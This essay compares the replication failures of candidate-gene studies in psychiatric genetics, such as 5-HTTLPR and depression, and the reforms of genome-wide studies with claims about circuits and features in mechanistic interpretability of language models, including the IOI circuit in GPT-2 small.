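# What genetics can teach interpretability about replication and the meaning of "function"

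## What are genes, circuits and features, and why compare claims about them?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets automatically. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability researchers try to describe what a model has learned by making claims about its parts, for example that one component detects repeated words or that one pattern of activity stands for the colour blue.

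Geneticists have made similar claims about genes for over a century. Many reported links between particular genes and human behaviour failed to replicate, meaning later studies looked for them and did not find them. A separate dispute, over how much of the human genome is "functional", was largely about what the word meant.

### Genes, variants and traits

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as a template for a protein or a working RNA molecule. Before this definition existed, geneticists in the early twentieth century inferred genes from the way characteristics passed through generations of plants and flies. They had Mendel's laws of inheritance, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology*, the mechanisms of gene reproduction, mutation and expression remained unknown.

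Any two people have nearly the same DNA. Where the sequence differs between people, geneticists call each version a variant. Most variants are changes to a single letter of the sequence, and many lie outside genes. A trait is anything measurable about an organism, such as height, blood pressure or a diagnosis of depression.

A variant is associated with a trait if people who carry it differ in that trait, on average, from people who do not, whatever the cause. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a variant that does nothing can show an association because it sits close to one that affects the trait. Amin, Potapczynski and Wilson (2025), in *Training Flexible Models of Genetic Variant Effects from Functional Annotations*, identify this correlation between neighbours as the reason that models of variant effects take so much computation to train.

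Effect size is how much the trait changes with each copy of the variant. If the trait is measured in standard deviations, a variant with frequency *p* and effect β per copy accounts for roughly 2*p*(1 − *p*)β² of the variation between people. Slate Star Codex's *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* (2018) uses 0.1% as an illustrative figure for how much of the variation in intelligence one gene might explain. For a variant with a frequency of one half, 0.1% corresponds to a β of about 0.045 standard deviations, or two thirds of an IQ point. An effect that small can be real, and a large enough sample will detect it, but it barely helps predict any one person's score.

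### Neurons, heads and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then transforms these lists. An activation is any number or list of numbers that the network computes between input and output. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input.

A neuron combines its inputs into a single number. An attention head is a larger unit that moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then passes on a transformed mixture of information from those tokens. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the tokens with high weights. A component is a neuron, a head or any other part that a researcher can single out and alter.

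A neuron would be easiest to interpret if it stood for one thing. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a neuron for "blue" would have a large activation at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing that activation would shift the output towards or away from blue things. But many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, so much of the field turned to features. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activations that researchers take to stand for something a person can name, and it may be spread over many neurons.

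Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation *h* as a sum

*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

in which the φs are directions from a long learned list and nearly all the αs are zero for any given input. In the standard version, training penalises two things, the error in the reconstruction and the total size of the αs. Neither penalty has anything to do with meaning. The names come afterwards, when a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a label.

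A circuit is a set of components and connections that carry out one behaviour of the network. Researchers look for circuits by changing a component's output and seeing how the network's behaviour changes. In ablation, they remove or overwrite the component's output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of these methods, distinguishes zero ablation, which sets the output to zero, from mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over many inputs. In activation patching, researchers copy a component's activation from one run of the network into another. If the network's output in the second run then moves towards its output in the first, the component was carrying information that affects the output.

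### The IOI circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model performs a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. If a sentence begins with Mary and John going to the store and continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small performs this task. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and it is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

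The network gives every possible next token a score, and Wang and colleagues measured how far the right name's score exceeded the other name's. Over 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, the average gap was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task to test sparse features, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same network. The most likely reason for the difference is that it uses a stricter measure, which requires the right name to outscore every other token, not just the other name.

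Their explanation involves 26 of the 144 heads, most of them serving a procedure with three steps:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and signal where.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S is for "subject") pass that signal to the end of the sentence, where it suppresses attention to "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

Other heads help with the detection in a different way, work against the right answer, or act as backups. Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads into seven classes.

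They found the circuit by working backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the network on an IOI sentence but patched in the head's activation from a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change travel only along the direct path from that head to the output. Patching any of three heads cut the score gap sharply. They called these heads name movers, then used patching again to find which earlier heads influenced them. A separate test supports the label "name mover". When the researchers fed names through these heads' weights alone, the same name appeared among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

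They tested the whole circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it. The remaining heads reproduced 87% of the original score gap. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness, and later work showed that it depends heavily on the method of ablation. They left the blocks of neurons between the attention layers in place throughout, so the 26 heads do not perform the task alone.

Faithfulness alone doesn't determine which heads belong in the circuit, either. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right answer, was about as faithful. The larger one looked better when Wang and colleagues knocked out more heads, at random or a class at a time, and checked whether the circuit and the network still agreed. But they also report that a deliberate search for damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the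 size of the original gap.

If the account is right that the network relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the network rank the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of John gave a rate of 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but a successful prediction is still better evidence than a plausible diagram.

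Tan (2024) criticized the field in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, saying that IOI was still the most interesting circuit found in any language model.

### Chance hits

Much of the trouble in genetics came from elementary statistics, which the 144 heads of GPT-2 small can illustrate. Suppose a researcher ablates each head in turn and tests whether performance on some task changes by more than chance would explain. (Wang and colleagues instead picked out the heads with large average effects.) The significance threshold, the cut-off for calling a result a hit, is conventionally 0.05. At that threshold, a head that does nothing still passes the test one time in twenty, and such a pass is a false positive. So if none of the heads mattered, the researcher should still expect about seven hits. If the tests were independent, the chance of no hits would be 0.95¹⁴⁴,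 which is less than one in a thousand.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If ten of the heads matter and the study has 50% power, the researcher finds about five of them, along with an average of 6.7 false positives from the other 134. More than half of the hits are then wrong, and they look just like the real ones.

The simplest correction for many tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, which eliminates almost all false positives but also makes real effects much harder to detect. For a standard bell-curve test, each real effect now has only about a 5% chance of detection, and the researcher will more likely than not find none of the ten. Four times as much data would raise each effect's chance to about 63%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure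 is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the hits. But a wide search for small effects needs a lot of data with any correction.

Skipping the correction can produce absurd results. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the fish that seemed to respond to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar test on a language model with random weights, which cannot have learned anything. The paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and checked many directions in each layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some passed the 0.05 threshold. The correction was left out on purpose and, according to the paper, should remove these hits, but other spurious findings survive it.

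### What the two fields have in common

Geneticists can test millions of variants against as many traits as they can measure. Interpretability researchers may have millions of SAE features to test, and can invent new tasks in an afternoon. Both can run far more tests than they will report, and some of those tests will come out positive by chance.

Researchers in both fields can also explain nearly anything they find. Enough is known about the biochemistry of genes that it is seldom hard to imagine a route from a gene to a trait. Researchers chose candidate genes because they could imagine such a route, as *Is It You or Your Environment?* (2026) recounts. They chose COMT because it affects dopamine in the front of the brain, and SLC6A4 because it affects the reuptake of serotonin. The findings still largely failed to replicate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the stronger claim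 that mechanistic stories about complex systems, such as neural networks, can be too easy to find, because several incompatible ones may fit the same behaviour equally well. Neither more data nor a stricter threshold would help with that.

*Rubbish DNA* (2016), a paper on how much of the human genome does anything useful, separates two senses in which biologists use the word "function". A part's causal-role function is what it does within some larger system. Its selected-effect function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, which explains why the part exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Interpretability papers seldom say which sense they intend, and this ambiguity affects how one describes the IOI circuit. The circuit includes induction heads, which other researchers had described as continuing a sequence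 that appeared earlier in the text, but here their output marks the position of the repeated name. One could say that these heads have two functions, or one function and a side effect, and ablating them cannot show which description is right.

Existing comparisons with genetics are short. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) calls removing an attention head loosely similar to a gene knockout, an experiment in which biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. Chris Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a self-described rough note, likens polysemantic neurons to genes with several unrelated effects and suggests that features might compete during training as genes do in evolution. Tan compares mechanistic interpretability to curing diseases by understanding every gene, which is powerful when it works but often slower than trying treatments to see what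 helps. Tan is arguing about efficiency and assumes that the claims about genes are true.

Critics of interpretability have mostly drawn on fields other than genetics. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends the double dissociation, a test from neuroscience in which damage to one region impairs only one ability and damage to another region impairs only a different one. The dead salmon comes from brain imaging, and the paper that borrows it takes its examples of reform, such as larger samples and registering a study's plan in advance, from psychology and the social sciences. An undated *Case Study* of the IOI circuit judges it by the standards of neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and the philosophy of science, but not genetics. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra prefers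 evolutionary biology, which is closer to genetics, over neuroscience as a model for the field. However, Saphra's lesson is to study how a network develops during training, and it doesn't address how to test many claims at once.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison that works through the candidate-gene failures or the dispute about the functional genome, which is a little surprising. Statisticians have noticed the underlying problem. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists, among the things its field could still develop, methods for handling the many tests involved in screening thousands of neurons for a circuit. Geneticists have been screening on that scale, and arguing about how to do it properly, for years.

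## Why did candidate-gene findings fail to replicate?

In the 1990s, psychiatric geneticists couldn't afford to screen the whole genome, but they could measure a few variants in a few hundred people. In candidate-gene studies, they picked variants they had some theoretical reason to suspect and checked whether people with a disorder carried them more often than people without it. For depression, the most popular candidate was 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of repeated DNA in the serotonin transporter gene, SLC6A4.

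5-HTTLPR, a variant in the serotonin transporter gene, was a sensible candidate for depression. The transporter pulls serotonin back into nerve cells, and a common class of antidepressants works by blocking it. The variant sits in the gene's promoter, a region that controls how much the cell reads the gene, and cells with the short version read the gene less than cells with the long one. The variant is also common, and large enough to measure cheaply. Border and colleagues (2019), who later tested the most popular depression candidates together, found that 38% of the studies they identified had examined 5-HTTLPR.

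### The Dunedin study

Early comparisons of people with and without depression gave inconsistent results. Caspi, Moffitt and colleagues (2003) suggested that the short version might harm only people under stress, which would explain the inconsistency. Geneticists call this a gene-by-environment interaction, in which the environment affects people with one genotype more than people with another, even if the genotype makes no difference on its own. Studies in mice gave the idea some support. Mice with a disrupted transporter gene were more fearful than normal mice under stress, but not otherwise.

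Caspi and colleagues tested the idea on 847 New Zealanders whom researchers in Dunedin had followed since age three. Of these, 147 had two short copies, 435 had one of each and 265 had two long copies. The participants used a calendar to help recall stressful events between ages 21 and 26, such as trouble with work, money, housing, health or relationships. At 26, 17% of them met the criteria for major depression in the past year.

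Stressful events predicted depression among people with a short copy, but not clearly among people with two long ones. Among people who had been through four or more stressful events, 33% of those with a short copy became depressed, compared with 17% of those without one. The interaction between genotype and stressful events had a p-value of 0.02 for self-reported symptoms and 0.056 for diagnosed depression. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect. Genotype alone had no significant effect.

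This was careful work by the standards of the time. The researchers tested whether people with a short copy simply had an inherited tendency to get into stressful situations. If so, events in their early twenties should also have "predicted" depression at 18 or 21, before the events happened, and they did not. The main result also held in questionnaires from people who knew the participants well, and when the researchers used childhood maltreatment as the stressor.

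But only 29 of the 847 people had two long copies and had been through four or more events, so the 17% figure represents five people. If three more of those 29 had been depressed, the 16-point gap would have shrunk to about five points. Caspi and colleagues wrote that it was premature to speculate about clinical uses until others had replicated the finding. By July 2018, the paper had more than 8,000 citations.

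### Fifteen years of follow-ups

Researchers disagreed about whether the finding had replicated. *Much touted depression risk gene may not add to risk after all*, a news release from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes a meta-analysis that pooled 14 studies with 14,250 people. For 10,943 of them, the researchers had the original data and could apply consistent definitions of stress and depression. They found no effect of the variant, with or without stress.

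Karg and colleagues (2011) objected that the earlier meta-analyses left out most of the literature. They pooled 54 studies with 40,749 people and reported strong evidence for the interaction, with a p-value of 0.00002. When they applied their method to only the studies in the earlier meta-analyses, the evidence disappeared, so the disagreement was about which studies to include. Their studies varied widely, with participants including medical interns, stroke survivors, children from Romanian orphanages and 23 patients with broken hips. Because the designs were too different to average the effects, they combined the p-values. Critics complained that this combined incompatible statistical models and included outcomes other than depression.

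A later pooled analysis by Bleys and colleagues (2018) did average the effects. *The serotonin theory of depression* (2022), a review of reviews, reports the result of that analysis as an odds ratio of 1.18, from 51 studies with 51,449 people. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome between two groups, and 1 means no difference. For an interaction, it compares how much stress raises the odds of depression in people with the variant and in people without it.

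All of these analyses of published results are weakened by whatever selection the results went through before publication. One way around this is to fix the analysis first, then collect the data from everyone who has it, published or not. Culverhouse, Bowes and colleagues (2013) made their plan public before the analysis began, in *Protocol for a collaborative meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression*. They invited every group that had published on the question and met criteria such as having genotyped at least 300 people, along with groups with suitable unpublished data. Each group then ran the same computer script on its own records.

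Culverhouse, Saccone and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction*, analysed 31 datasets with 38,802 people of European ancestry. They found no convincing interaction for any combination of stressor, type of depression and age group. For childhood maltreatment and lifetime depression, the odds ratio was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.21). In the same data, women and people exposed to stress clearly had a higher risk of depression, so the measurements were good enough to detect established effects.

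A few of the many analyses had p-values below 0.05, as some would by chance. Two, in young adults, supported the hypothesis, but they included only 583 and 1,142 people. In both, stress also appeared to protect against depression, which casts doubt on the data. Two others had p-values below 0.05 but found effects in opposite directions.

Moffitt and Caspi criticised the project for excluding small studies, which may measure stress more carefully, and for including lifetime depression, which may have started before the stress. Culverhouse and colleagues ran analyses with and without information on timing, and also tried adding the 2003 results to the relevant pools. None of these analyses gave a significant result. They also pointed to a separate study in Christchurch that failed to replicate the finding, despite having a similar design and a similar sample from the same island of New Zealand.

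They concluded that any interaction must be modest and limited to particular situations, which seems about right. The confidence interval for maltreatment still includes the 1.18 that Bleys and colleagues reported, so a weak interaction could exist. An interaction strong enough to detect in a sample of 847 people is much less plausible.

### Novel findings and replication attempts

5-HTTLPR was one of many such cases. Duncan and Keller (2011) reviewed 103 studies of interactions between candidate genes and environments in psychiatry, published between 2000 and 2009. They separated first reports of an interaction from attempts to replicate someone else's (Medical Xpress, 2011). Results were significant in 96% of the first reports, compared with 27% of the replication attempts. The median sample was 345 people.

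The 96% success rate is implausibly high. Even if every new hypothesis had been true, the studies would have needed an average power of about 96% to succeed that often, and a few hundred people cannot provide that for small effects. Either many failures went unpublished or researchers kept analysing their data until they found a positive result, and probably both.

The 27% replication rate is well above the 5% expected by chance, so some of the interactions may have been real. However, the replication attempts that found nothing had larger samples than the ones that succeeded, even though real effects should be easier to find in larger samples. We would expect this pattern if small studies are mostly published when they succeed, while large ones are published either way.

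### How many positive findings are true?

Suppose researchers test 1,000 variants, of which ten affect depression. If their studies have 10% power, they will detect about one of the ten. At a threshold of 0.05, they will also get about 50 false positives from the other 990. So only about 2% of their positive findings will be true.

In general, if the prior is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, then

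share of positive findings that are true = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × threshold)

With a prior of 0.01, power of 0.10 and a significance threshold of 0.05, the share of significant findings that are true is 0.001/0.0505, or about 2%. Raising the power to 80% increases that share only to 14%, because there are still 49.5 false positives for every 1,000 associations tested. Reducing their number requires a stricter threshold, and genome-wide studies use a far stricter one.

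The same arithmetic helps explain why so many follow-ups settled so little. Each significant result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by the study's power divided by its significance threshold. At 10% power and a 5% threshold, that is a factor of two, so a successful replication raises the probability from 2% to about 4%. A failed replication also barely changes the odds, multiplying them by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. With 80% power, a success would multiply the odds by 16 and a failure would cut them to about a fifth. A literature of weak studies can therefore accumulate mixed results for many years without giving anyone much reason to change their mind.

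The prior of 1 in 100 is an assumption, and candidate-gene researchers would have said that their knowledge of biology made their guesses much better than that. Border and colleagues eventually tested this by comparing candidate genes with genes that nobody had a theory about.

### Why small studies exaggerate

When Border and colleagues wrote, the strongest single variant in the latest genome-wide study of depression had an odds ratio of 1.044 per copy. For someone whose risk of depression is 15%, one copy would raise it to about 15.6%. They calculated that detecting this effect with 80% power, at a significance threshold of 0.05, takes about 34,100 people, half of them with depression.

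A standard approximation gives nearly the same number. If *p* is the frequency of the variant and OR its odds ratio, the required sample is roughly

*N* ≈ 7.85 / (0.25 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (ln OR)²)

where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and threshold. For a variant with a frequency of one half, this is about 34,000. Because the effect enters as a square, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

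A study of 345 people, the median sample size in Duncan and Keller's review, would have only about 6% power to detect the same variant, barely above the 5% false-positive rate. Because estimates from so few people are noisy, an estimated odds ratio would be significant only if it were about 1.35 or higher, or below about 0.74. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for odds ratios, that is at least seven times the size of the true effect. About a fifth of the significant results would have the wrong sign, suggesting that the variant protects people.

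Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. It can happen without any cheating, because it follows from reporting only estimates that pass a threshold when the true effect is too small to pass without luck. A researcher who takes the published effect at face value may then plan a study far too small to find the real one. Tests for interactions usually have even less power. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026), a review of research on genes and exercise, warns that interaction estimates from small and moderate samples can change direction from one group of participants to another.

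This complicates the figure of 2%. If thousands of variants each affect depression very slightly, then far more than one in 100 candidates might have some effect. With a prior of one half and 6% power, the formula gives about 55% of positive findings as true, but only in the sense that the effect is not exactly zero. The published effect sizes would still be far off, and some would have the wrong sign.

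### Flexible analysis and selective reporting

The calculations so far assume that each study makes one test. But *I Just Ran a Thousand Analyses* (2015) points out that researchers studying these interactions can often define the gene, the environment and the outcome in several ways, and should expect some combinations to be significant by chance.

The follow-ups to Caspi and colleagues show how flexible analysis can produce false positives. Some counted the number of short copies, some compared people with two short copies to everyone else, and some compared people with any short copy to people with none. Several found the interaction only in women. Three ways of coding the gene, a choice between men, women and everyone, two kinds of stress and two measures of depression give 36 possible analyses. If these were independent and each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false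 positive would be 84%. They overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is still far above 5%. Each choice may be reasonable on its own, and a researcher who makes it after seeing the data may not notice that they have in effect run more than one test.

Selection can continue after publication. De Vries, Roest and colleagues, in *Citation bias and selective focus on positive findings in the literature* (2016), examined 73 primary studies of 5-HTTLPR, stress and depression. They argued that authors often presented negative results as positive in their abstracts, and that other researchers cited papers with this slant more. A published reply, *Bias in the measurement of bias* (2016), argues that four choices of method skewed these results, and that the vast majority of the papers do disclose their mixed and negative findings. The case against candidate genes doesn't depend on this dispute,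 because Border and colleagues analyzed genetic data directly and did not use the published findings as evidence.

### Eighteen genes at once

Border and colleagues searched the medical literature from 1991 to 2016 and found 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. For 16 of them, most studies had focused on one particular variant. They then registered their analysis plan and tested these variants and genes in several large samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, with 621,214 people in total. Most of the detailed information came from UK Biobank, which holds DNA and health records from about half a million British volunteers.

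The significance threshold was 0.05/16, or about 0.003, for the variants and 0.05/18 for the genes. It was deliberately generous, correcting for the number of variants or genes but not for the eight measures of depression or the many ways of testing for interactions. A genome-wide study would have required a p-value below 0.00000005.

Only one variant passed, and on only one of the measures. Each copy of a version of COMT lowered the score for current symptoms by about 1.7%, and reliably detecting an effect that small would take more than 100,000 people. With more than 120 such tests across all the variants and measures, a single hit is unremarkable. None of the 512 interaction tests passed, though chance alone should produce one or two hits on average. The interaction between 5-HTTLPR and childhood trauma had an odds ratio of 0.988, with a p-value of 0.91.

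The tests of whole genes, which combined the common variants in and around each one, found one possible exception. DRD2, a dopamine receptor gene, was strongly associated with diagnosed depression in the largest sample, and the association remained significant after correction for every gene in the genome. But DRD2 had no significant effect in UK Biobank. Border and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy and left open whether the association was real.

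The most damaging result for the candidate-gene approach was that the 18 candidates, as a set, were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. Plausible reasoning about serotonin and dopamine had therefore done no better than picking genes at random, and a low prior was about right.

Border and colleagues also tried to replicate 16 variants that a genome-wide study had found without any theory about which genes mattered. Three passed the same threshold in UK Biobank. The effects were so small that the median power to detect them was only 14%, and between two and seven replications were expected. The result fell within that range, which shows that real effects could be detected in the data.

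### The defenders' replies

Supporters of candidate genes offered several explanations for such failures, including that large studies measure depression badly. A short questionnaire given to 100,000 people may miss what clinical interviews with 300 people would catch, and the measurement error could hide a real effect.

Border and colleagues ran simulations to check whether bad data could have hidden real effects in their sample. They used the smallest effects that a study of 1,000 people would have had a 50% chance of detecting. Even if half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma had been assigned at random, their power to detect these effects would have been close to 100%. Stricter criteria for depression also made no difference to the results. And childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by a factor of 1.66 in the same data, which would be surprising if the measurements were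 very poor.

Another reply was that earlier genome-wide studies couldn't refute 5-HTTLPR and several other candidates because they had never tested them directly. These candidates are repeats, and the chips that large studies use to read DNA detect single-letter changes. Border and colleagues filled this gap by imputation, which means inferring an unmeasured variant from its measured neighbours. They learned which neighbours go with which version of a repeat from two other datasets that included both. In checks on people outside the training data, the inferred versions matched the measured ones at least 92% of the time. The repeats did no better than the other candidates.

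The remaining reply, that the genes matter only in certain environments, is the hardest to rule out, because there is always another environment to test. Border and colleagues tested childhood trauma, adult trauma, recent trauma, neighbourhood deprivation and whether a stressful event had set off the depression. Caspi and colleagues had already argued that the failed replications mostly used brief questionnaires about stress, while studies using interviews and objective records found positive results. UK Biobank also used questionnaires, and the definition of adult trauma was broad enough to include 59% of participants. The simulation accounts for random errors in these reports, but it can't show what would have happened with a different kind of stress.

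*Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk* (2022) makes this defence. It pools 22 studies with 27,383 people and reports an interaction with chronic stress, at an odds ratio of 1.43, but none with acute stress. This difference could be real, but splitting stress into two kinds is the sort of choice that produces false positives, and pooling existing studies can't undo selective publication. Culverhouse and colleagues' interval for childhood maltreatment, which is often prolonged, excludes an effect as large as 1.43. A preregistered study in a new sample could settle the matter.

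*Conceptual Issues in Psychiatric Gene-Environment Interaction Research*, a letter to the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, answered Duncan and Keller with a different defence, arguing that many supposed risk variants are really plasticity variants, which make people more sensitive to both good and bad environments. That might explain why such a variant has no effect on average. But carriers should still suffer more from trauma than other people, and the interaction tests were designed to detect that difference.

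### A candidate that held up

Some candidate-gene findings did replicate. In 1993, researchers at Duke University reported that people with late-onset Alzheimer's disease were unusually likely to carry a version of the APOE gene called ε4. Other groups soon confirmed the link, and genome-wide studies have kept finding it. APOE codes for a protein that transports cholesterol and other fats.

The link between ε4 and Alzheimer's disease held up mainly because the effect is very large. In people of European ancestry, one copy of ε4 roughly triples the odds of the disease, and two copies raise them more than tenfold. About 14% of the copies of the gene in that population are ε4. At that frequency, and with an odds ratio of three per copy, around 40 patients and 40 healthy people would be enough for 80% power, so even the small studies of the 1990s were large enough to detect the effect.

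Large effects also make replication informative. If each study has 95% power, a significant result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 19. Starting from a prior of 1 in 100, three significant results in a row would raise the probability to about 99%. At 10% power, they would raise it to only 7 or 8%.

The prior was also better than 1 in 100. The Duke researchers knew that the APOE protein binds to amyloid, the substance that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, but candidate-gene researchers could usually find a story like that. The Duke researchers also knew from studies of affected families that relatives with the disease tended to share a region of chromosome 19 that contains APOE. Those studies had searched for shared DNA without assuming anything about what the genes there do.

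APOE was also one of the 18 candidate genes for depression that Border and colleagues tested. Its smallest p-value across seven measures of depression was 0.09.

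## What did geneticists change, and which problems did each change solve?

In the mid-2000s, chips that measure hundreds of thousands of variants at once became cheap enough for large studies, so researchers no longer had to guess which genes mattered. In a genome-wide association study, or GWAS, they compare people with and without a disorder at every variant on the chip. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, a scan of 500,000 variants would produce about 25,000 hits by chance, which would have made the false-positive problem much worse. To avoid this, geneticists adopted a far stricter threshold, along with other rules for errors that no threshold can prevent.

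### The genome-wide threshold

The standard threshold for a GWAS is a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.05 divided by a million. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, trace it to a 1996 proposal by Risch and Merikangas, who imagined separately testing both versions of five variants in each of 100,000 genes, a million tests in all. Humans turned out to have far fewer genes, but the threshold stayed in use because better estimates came out close to it.

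Those estimates allow for the correlation between neighbouring variants, which makes the number of independent tests much smaller than the number of variants. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* reports that, in people of European descent, testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 letters is equivalent to about 150 independent tests. The genome has about 6,000 such stretches, so the total is about 900,000 independent tests.

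Dudbridge and Gusnanto instead took genetic data from 2,989 British people who had not been selected for any disease, labelled a random half of them "cases", and tested for differences between the halves. They did this 10,000 times. Because the labels were random, the smallest p-value in each round showed how extreme a result chance alone could produce. They estimated that a scan of every variant would need a p-value threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ to keep the risk of even one false positive at 5%.

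They also argued that the threshold should reflect the whole genome, even if a study tests only part of it. Suppose a researcher picks one variant at random, tests it and gets a p-value of 0.05. With only one test there is nothing to correct for, but believing the result would be absurd because there was almost no reason to expect an association. The same argument applies to candidate genes if, as Border and colleagues found for depression, the candidates are no better than random picks.

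The share of positive findings that are true depends heavily on the significance threshold. Suppose a study with 80% power tests a million independent variants, 100 of which affect a disease. It detects 80 of those 100. At a threshold of 0.05, it also produces about 50,000 false positives, so less than 0.2% of its findings are true. At 5 × 10⁻⁸, it produces an average of 0.05 false positives, and about 99.9% of its findings are true.

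The strict threshold misses many real effects. Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, simulated a threshold ten times looser. Most of the additional findings were real, with 18% false in studies of about 20,000 people and 8% false in studies of more than 120,000. Chen and colleagues still recommend the strict threshold when following up a false lead is expensive, as with breeding a new strain of mice, but consider the looser one reasonable for cheap follow-ups in large studies.

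### Pooled samples

A stricter threshold requires more people, but the sample size grows much more slowly than the threshold tightens. For the variant with an odds ratio of 1.044 in the previous section, 80% power required about 34,100 people at a threshold of 0.05. The same approximation gives about 170,000 at 5 × 10⁻⁸, so a threshold a million times stricter requires a sample only about five times as large.

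Few research groups could recruit 85,000 people with depression, so they formed consortia to combine their data or results. The number of findings grew quickly. *Genome-wide association study of depression phenotypes in UK Biobank* (2018) reported 17 regions of the genome associated with depression, using data from 322,580 people. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations implicating cell types*, published by the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium in 2025, used data from 688,808 people with depression and 4,364,225 without it, in 29 countries. It reported 697 associations in 635 regions, 293 of them new.

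When the consortium tested whole genes, it found that 1,568 out of 18,737 were associated with depression. The strongest evidence was for one of the old candidates, DRD2, a dopamine receptor gene about which Border and colleagues had reached no firm conclusion. This is only weak support for the candidate-gene method, since at that rate 18 genes picked at random would include one or two associated with depression. It's also uncertain whether DRD2 is the gene responsible, because a method that ranks genes by other biological evidence gave a neighbouring gene, NCAM1, nearly the same score.

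The study also addresses the complaint that large samples measure depression badly. Only 4% of its effective European sample came from clinical interviews, and the rest came from health records, questionnaires and people's own reports of a diagnosis. But the genetic correlations between these four definitions of depression were between 0.78 and 0.88, where 1 would mean that genetic variants had identical effects on each. At 569 of the 570 regions in the European data, the researchers found no evidence that the effect depended on the definition.

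Even combined, these associations predict little about any one person. A polygenic score adds up a person's variants, weighting each by its estimated effect. In people of European ancestry, the consortium's score explained 5.8% of the variation in liability to depression. Given one person with depression and one without, the one with depression would have the higher score about 62% of the time.

### Replication

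A tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out a mistake. If a laboratory makes different errors in reading the DNA of patients and healthy people, the errors can look like an association. A second study with different people and equipment may expose these errors.

Geneticists had been replicating findings for years without agreeing on what counted. For example, researchers linked the gene DTNBP1 to schizophrenia in Irish families, and others "confirmed" the link elsewhere in Europe, but the studies implicated different versions of the gene. In 2007 two US agencies, the National Cancer Institute and the National Human Genome Research Institute, convened a group to set criteria. The NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies (2007), in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, proposed that a replication should

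- include enough people to distinguish the proposed effect from no effect;
- use an independent sample from a similar population, and measure the same or a very similar trait;
- test the same variant, or one almost perfectly correlated with it, using the original statistical model first;
- find an effect in the same direction and of similar size.

Many follow-ups of 5-HTTLPR would have failed these criteria because they coded the gene differently or measured a different outcome. The group also warned against splitting an adequate sample into two underpowered ones just to report a replication. It urged journals to publish well-run studies with null results.

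Chen and colleagues describe GWAS results as robust and reproducible, and give much of the credit to the strict significance threshold. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* predicted in 2008 that GWAS findings would be very difficult to replicate, even in powerful and well-designed studies, but that prediction now looks wrong.

### Differences in ancestry

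*Replication in genome wide association studies* points out that replication doesn't help if the second study has the same bias as the first. In genetics, the most important shared bias is population stratification, which comes from ancestry.

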